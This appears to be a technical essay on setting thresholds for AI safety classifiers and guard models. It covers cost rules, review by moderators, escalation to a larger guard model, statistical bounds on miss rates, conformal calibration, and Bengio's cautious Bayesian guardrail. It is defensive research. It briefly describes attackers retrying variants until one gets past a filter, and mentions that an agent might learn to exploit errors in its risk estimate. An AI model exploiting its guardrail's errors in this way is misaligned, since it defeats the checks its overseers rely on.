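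Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $c_{FA}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{miss}$ the cost of a miss. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is benign, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FA}$. Allowing is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is $p\,c_{miss}$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

$p > \frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FA} + c_{miss}}$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking is 1%. Counting a false alarm as one unit of loss, a request with a 2% probability of harm has an expected loss of 0.98 if the operator blocks it and 1.98 if not. By the same rule, the Reflex-Guard filter's threshold of 0.25 makes sense if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm.

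The operator must first adjust the classifier's probability for how rare harmful requests are in real traffic. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, applying the 1% threshold to a score calibrated on balanced data would block requests that have only a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

### When disagreement is worth something

Disagreement among the classifiers doesn't affect a single choice between blocking and allowing a request. The expected loss from allowing it is the average of $p_\theta\,c_{miss}$ over the classifiers, which equals $\bar{p}\,c_{miss}$, where $\bar{p}$ is their average probability.

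Disagreement between classifiers matters when the operator can get more information before deciding. Suppose ten equally plausible classifiers all give one request a 2% probability of harm. For another request, nine give 0% and one gives 20%, which also averages 2%. At a threshold of 1%, the operator should block both. If wrongly blocking a harmless request counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.98 for each.

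Suppose the operator can find out which classifier is right. For the request on which they agree, this information is worth nothing because it doesn't change the decision. For the other request, the operator has a 90% chance of learning that it is harmless and allowing it with no loss, and a 10% chance of learning that the probability of harm is 20% and blocking it with an expected loss of 0.8. The overall expected loss falls from 0.98 to 0.08, so the information is worth up to 0.90.

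A reviewer who always discovers the truth would be equally useful for both requests. Such a review is worth its cost $c_r$ when

$c_r < \min\{(1-p)\,c_{FA},\; p\,c_{miss}\}$

If the operator considers a review a fifth as bad as a false alarm, it should allow requests with less than about a 0.2% chance of being harmful, block those above 80% and review everything in between. Aleatoric uncertainty often survives a review, because a person who reads the question about household cleaners, for example, can't tell who is asking it either. A better-informed judge is more likely to resolve epistemic uncertainty. The same is true of labels, and a label on a disputed request also improves later decisions about similar ones.

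Neither kind of review helps much with attacks that every classifier confidently labels harmless. If the averaged probability of harm is 0.01%, allowing the request has an expected loss of about 0.01, so the operator would estimate that any review is worth at most about 0.01.

### Sharing the work with moderators

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), which predates current guard models, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues studied in detail how to allocate limited review capacity. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussion-page comments, 9.6% of which are toxic. They tested the classifiers on other Wikipedia comments and, to see the effect of distribution shift, on comments from about 50 news sites, where 2.5% of comments are toxic.

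All the classifiers used BERT, a small language model from 2018. The researchers compared a single network, Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, a deep ensemble of ten networks, the distance-aware method SNGP, and an ensemble of SNGP networks. They trained each once with log loss and once with focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight.

In each test, a reviewer saw a fixed share of the comments, from 0.1% to 20%, and the classifier decided the rest. One strategy sent the reviewer the comments with the highest probability of being toxic. The other sent those with the highest $p(1-p)$, which peaks at a probability of 0.5. The reviewer was a simulation that never made mistakes. The joint accuracy is then

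$A + \alpha E$

where $A$ is the classifier's own accuracy, $\alpha$ is the share of comments reviewed, and $E$ is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier had got wrong. For example, if the classifier is right 92% of the time, and 40% of the 10% it sends for review are mistakes, the joint accuracy is 96%.

The table gives results for training with the log loss. The last two columns average $E$ across budgets, up to one large enough to catch every mistake:

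| Method | AUC, Wikipedia | AUC, news sites | Average $E$, Wikipedia | Average $E$, news sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.973 | 0.780 | 0.405 | 0.358 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.973 | 0.781 | 0.402 | 0.371 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.974 | 0.785 | 0.405 | 0.348 |
| SNGP | 0.974 | 0.770 | 0.406 | 0.366 |
| SNGP ensemble | 0.974 | 0.775 | 0.416 | 0.366 |

The five methods differed little. On the Wikipedia comments, reviewing uncertain comments instead of the most toxic-looking ones improved the joint AUC more than any change of method did, at every budget. Kivlichan and colleagues report gains of more than 30 percentage points in $E$ and about 0.01 in joint AUC. Under the toxicity strategy, reviewers spend much of their time confirming verdicts that were already right.

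The advantage in joint accuracy disappeared at larger review budgets. On Wikipedia, the toxicity strategy did better once the reviewer saw more than 10% of comments. On the news sites, with log loss training, it did better from 5%. The researchers think this is probably because the classifiers' false alarm rate was higher than their miss rate, so checking enough flagged comments uncovered more mistakes.

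Accuracy is as misleading here as it was for ToxicChat. The single network had a much lower AUC on the news sites than on Wikipedia, yet its accuracy was higher (96% compared with 92%). A program that called every comment harmless would have been more accurate than all five methods trained with the log loss.

The study supports sending uncertain cases to people, as do Hu's later abstention results with general-purpose language models. But the study doesn't test whether epistemic uncertainty is a better way to choose those cases. The score $p(1-p)$ depends only on the averaged probability, so a comment that splits an ensemble can get the same score as one that every member puts at 0.5. The score also weights both kinds of mistake equally. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a perfect review reduces expected harm the most at a probability of 1%, where it prevents 0.99 times the harm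 of a false alarm, compared with 0.5 times at a probability of 50%.

### Escalating to a larger guard model

A larger guard model can recheck a classifier's decision much faster than a person can. The cascades described earlier use the first classifier's score to decide when to run the larger model. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a separate classifier, called a router, to make that decision.

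On the WildGuardMix test set, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.670 and the 8-billion-parameter version had 0.705. An ideal router that used the larger model's verdict only when it was right and the smaller model was wrong would reach 0.810, with the larger model deciding 5.1% of the items.

The real router takes the smaller model's internal activations as input, so it adds little computation. It is a three-layer network with a Gaussian distribution over its weights. The researchers trained it by variational inference but draw only one sample of the weights for each prediction, so its results are not evidence that Bayesian averaging helps.

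For comparison, they also escalated requests whenever the entropy of the smaller model's verdict exceeded 0.5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of harm between about 11% and 89%. These are averages over six benchmarks, with running time relative to the smaller model's total:

| System | F1 | Harmful items caught | Flags that were correct | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model only | 0.679 | 73% | 66% | 1.0 |
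| Larger model only | 0.750 | 72% | 80% | 4.2 |
| Escalate on entropy | 0.742 | 73% | 77% | 2.3 |
| Escalate on entropy after temperature scaling | 0.751 | 72% | 80% | 4.7 |
| SafeRoute | 0.748 | 75% | 77% | 1.8 |

SafeRoute nearly matched the larger model's F1 in less than half the time. Most of the gain over the smaller model came from fewer false alarms, since the larger model caught no more harmful items than the smaller one. Temperature scaling moved so many probabilities into the escalation range that running both models took longer than running the larger one alone. A higher entropy cutoff would presumably have avoided some of the escalations.

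Lee and colleagues point out that entropy shows where the smaller model is unsure, but not whether the larger model would do better. Their router's choices matched the ideal ones with an average F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.35 for entropy, although entropy did better on one of the six benchmarks. Among the jailbreaks they examined, both the ideal and the trained router sent persuasion attacks to the larger model most often.

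They also prove that the router's expected log loss exceeds the ideal router's by at most $M\sqrt{e}$, where $e$ is the share of requests it sends to the wrong model and $M$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' losses. The square root makes this guarantee loose. If $M$ is 1 and the router misroutes 4% of requests, its expected log loss could be as much as 0.2 above the ideal router's.

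A router is hard to train on a small red-team set because it learns from cases in which the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds. If these make up 5% of the data, 2,000 labelled examples contain only about 100. Lee and colleagues had a large training set and added seven paraphrases of every example. This improved the router, but more paraphrases helped little, probably because they were too similar. They acknowledge that the router may choose badly if its training data don't cover the requests it receives, so it may fail on the same new strategies as the guard model.

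### What a few examples can prove

A small test set limits how much a developer can know about any threshold, however good the classifier. If the true miss rate is $m$, the probability of catching all of $n$ independent attacks is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$

For large $n$, this is close to $3/n$.

| Independent attacks, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
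|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A classifier that catches all 50 test attacks could still miss more than one attack in 20 overall. If it misses one of the 50, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to 9.1%.

The attacks must also be independent. Suppose the 50 consist of ten from each of five strategies. They are then equivalent to about 17 independent attacks, using the earlier rough estimate of 0.22 for the correlation within a strategy, and the bound rises to 16%. If the attacks in each strategy are near-copies, the bound is closer to 45%.

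The same formula applies to false alarms. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 independent benign requests with no false alarms. Ordinary traffic can supply them. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 contains 0.3 harmful requests on average, so the developer only needs to check the few that the classifier flags.

### Choosing a threshold by rank

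Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate and doesn't require accurate probabilities. The developer takes $n$ attacks that played no part in training, runs the classifier on them and sorts their scores. To miss at most a share $\alpha$ of attacks, the developer computes

$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and uses the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold. The filter blocks any request that scores at least that high.

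With 50 attacks and a target of 5%, $k$ is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. If the next attack is like the other 50, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 51. It gets past the filter only if it ranks first or second from the bottom, so the probability of a miss is 2/51, or 3.9%. With a target of 1% and fewer than 99 attacks, $k$ is 0, and the only way to guarantee the target is to block everything.

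The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated classifier, but it doesn't limit false alarms. If the second-lowest attack score is 0.001, the filter may have to block a lot of ordinary traffic. The 3.9% is also an average over all the sets of 50 attacks the developer might have drawn. For the set actually drawn, the miss rate could be higher, with a 95% upper bound of 9.1%.

The argument requires the 51 attacks to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than independence, but attackers still violate it when they try variants until one passes, because the request that passes has been selected for its low score. At a miss rate of 3.9%, 50 independent attempts have an 86% chance of at least one success.

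A new strategy violates exchangeability too, because its attacks don't resemble the ones used for calibration. A developer might instead treat whole strategies as exchangeable, each represented by one attack. With five strategies, the strictest possible threshold is the lowest of the five scores, and the attack representing a sixth strategy falls below it with probability 1/6. No statistical method can guarantee a lower probability from five exchangeable strategies unless it makes further assumptions or blocks everything.

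### Acting on the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

The cost rule uses the averaged probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious alternative, in which the system acts on the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible. The paper considers an AI agent that chooses actions, and each hypothesis is a complete theory of how the data arise and how likely each action is to cause harm. For a safety classifier, each hypothesis can be treated as one possible classifier, and the action as allowing a request.

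They compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the right expert is in the minority, the average estimate can be far too low, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the right expert's.

The cautious rule ignores hypotheses with very little support. It ranks them from most to least probable after seeing the data $D$, and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all those ranked above it. Call the resulting set $S_\alpha$, and let $h^*$ be the true hypothesis, with prior probability $P(h^*)$. If $\alpha < \delta P(h^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

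$P(\text{harm} \mid x, h^*, D) \le \max_{h \in S_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, h, D)$

for every situation $x$ and at every point in time. The observations don't have to be independent, so the agent's earlier decisions can influence the later data.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the set of hypotheses must be very inclusive. If the true hypothesis had a prior probability of 1% and the developer wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. Any hypothesis with at least 0.05% of the posterior probability can then block an action.

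The paper's second bound applies to independent data from a fixed distribution, and it uses the single hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior probability, so any hypothesis with a higher product must predict more harm. The chosen hypothesis therefore never underestimates the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

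Both bounds assume that the true hypothesis is on a countable list (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and has a positive prior probability. A linear probe with continuous weights doesn't meet this condition directly, because any exact setting of its weights has a prior probability of zero. The bounds also assume that the system can compute the posterior, which isn't feasible for a full language model.

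Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, considers leaving out a plausible hypothesis the most serious type of approximation error, because it can make the system confidently wrong about harm. Wrongly including an implausible hypothesis mostly makes the system too cautious. He also advises against having people label examples of harm, because a model could easily overfit them, and this risk applies to a classifier trained only on red-team labels. He would prefer the system to infer what counts as harm from human culture as a whole.

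### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a game small enough for exact calculation. Each turn, an agent chooses one of ten actions, each described by ten features that are either present or absent. The reward is the number of features the action shares with a hidden pattern, plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a limit, the game "explodes" and ends, so the actions with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The agent updates the probability of each of the 1,024 possible patterns after every turn, for up to 25 turns.

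A guardrail forbids any action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion is above a cutoff. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each of several guardrails:

- With a strict cutoff, the averaged probability prevented all explosions. With looser cutoffs, explosions were frequent.
- With a small $\alpha$, the cautious rule forbade nearly everything, so there were few explosions but little reward.
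- With $\alpha$ close to 1, the rule considers only the most probable hypotheses and allowed many explosions.
- With $\alpha$ in between, the cautious rule performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

Even when the calculations were exact and the true hypothesis was on the list, the cautious rule had no clear advantage over a strict cutoff applied to the average. With a cutoff of 10%, explosions were common even for a guardrail that knew the hidden pattern. If 25 actions each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. Likewise, a filter's threshold limits the risk of each request it allows, but not the total risk over millions of requests.

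Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes open problems including excessive caution, the difficulty of estimating posteriors, and the possibility that an agent will learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate. An attacker could exploit those errors too.

### The debate over ensembles

A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, questions whether the cautious rule needs Bayesian methods. One participant recalls that ensembles of a few capable models, often about four, seemed to do better than Bayesian logistic regression on learned features. This informal recollection is weak evidence.

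A more general objection is that training an ensemble already amounts to drawing a few hypotheses from the posterior. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* likewise argues that the average of an ensemble approximates the Bayesian one. Using the full posterior would then mainly add improbable hypotheses, and a system that stopped whenever one of them predicted harm would hardly ever act. For instance, the hypothesis that anything humans don't understand is harmful may be probable enough to block many useful actions.

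Proponents replied that a full posterior would let operators choose how probable a hypothesis must be before it affects the decision, and lower that bar when more is at stake. Critics answered that operators can already vary the threshold of an ordinary classifier or ensemble. They added that Bayesian methods don't guarantee good generalisation or rule out rare failures without further assumptions about the prior and the data.

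The bound on misses helps to judge the claim about ensembles. Even if ten members are independent draws from the posterior and none predicts harm, hypotheses that do predict harm could still have up to 26% of the posterior weight, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 0.05%, the developer would need about 6,000 draws, none predicting harm. Drawing that many is impractical for a guard model but takes little compute for a linear probe. A small ensemble can therefore miss hypotheses that a well-sampled posterior would include.

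More draws don't resolve the other two objections. Among 6,000 plausible probes, a few will probably classify almost any unusual request as harmful, and the bandit game shows how damaging such vetoes can be. The critics are also right about guarantees, because the bound holds only if the true hypothesis is on the list. If every plausible classifier relies on role-play, the maximum can be as misleading as the average.

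### Five classifiers and two rules

Suppose an ensemble has five equally plausible members and the operator's threshold is 1%. Four members give a request a 0.1% probability of harm and the fifth gives it 3%. The average is 0.68%, so the cost rule allows the request. The maximum is 3%, so the cautious rule blocks it. (To have 95% confidence in the bound, the operator would need an $\alpha$ below $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$, which keeps all five members in the set.)

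To compare false alarms, suppose each member gives 3% to a random 0.5% of benign requests and 0.1% to the rest, independently of the others. If two members give 3%, the average is 1.26%, so the average exceeds the threshold whenever at least two members raise an alarm. The maximum exceeds it whenever at least one does:

| Rule | False alarms per million benign requests |
|---|---|
| One member alone | 5,000 |
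| Average of five | 248 |
| Maximum of five | 24,751 |

The cautious rule produces 100 times as many false alarms as the average. The difference would be smaller if the members' false alarms overlapped, and it would disappear if all the members flagged the same requests.

In return, the operator gets protection against attacks that only one member recognises. Suppose there are 20 of these for every million benign requests. The cautious rule blocks all 20, which is equivalent to avoiding $20 \times 99 = 1{,}980$ false alarms, but it adds about 24,500. The benefit would outweigh the added false alarms only if there were at least 248 such attacks per million benign requests, for example while someone was using a new strategy on a large scale.

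The operator can also send the requests that exactly one member flags, about 2.5% of traffic, to a larger guard model. These requests include 20 attacks, so a perfect second check is worth about 8% of the cost of a false alarm per request. A human review would probably cost more than that, but a larger guard model might cost less.
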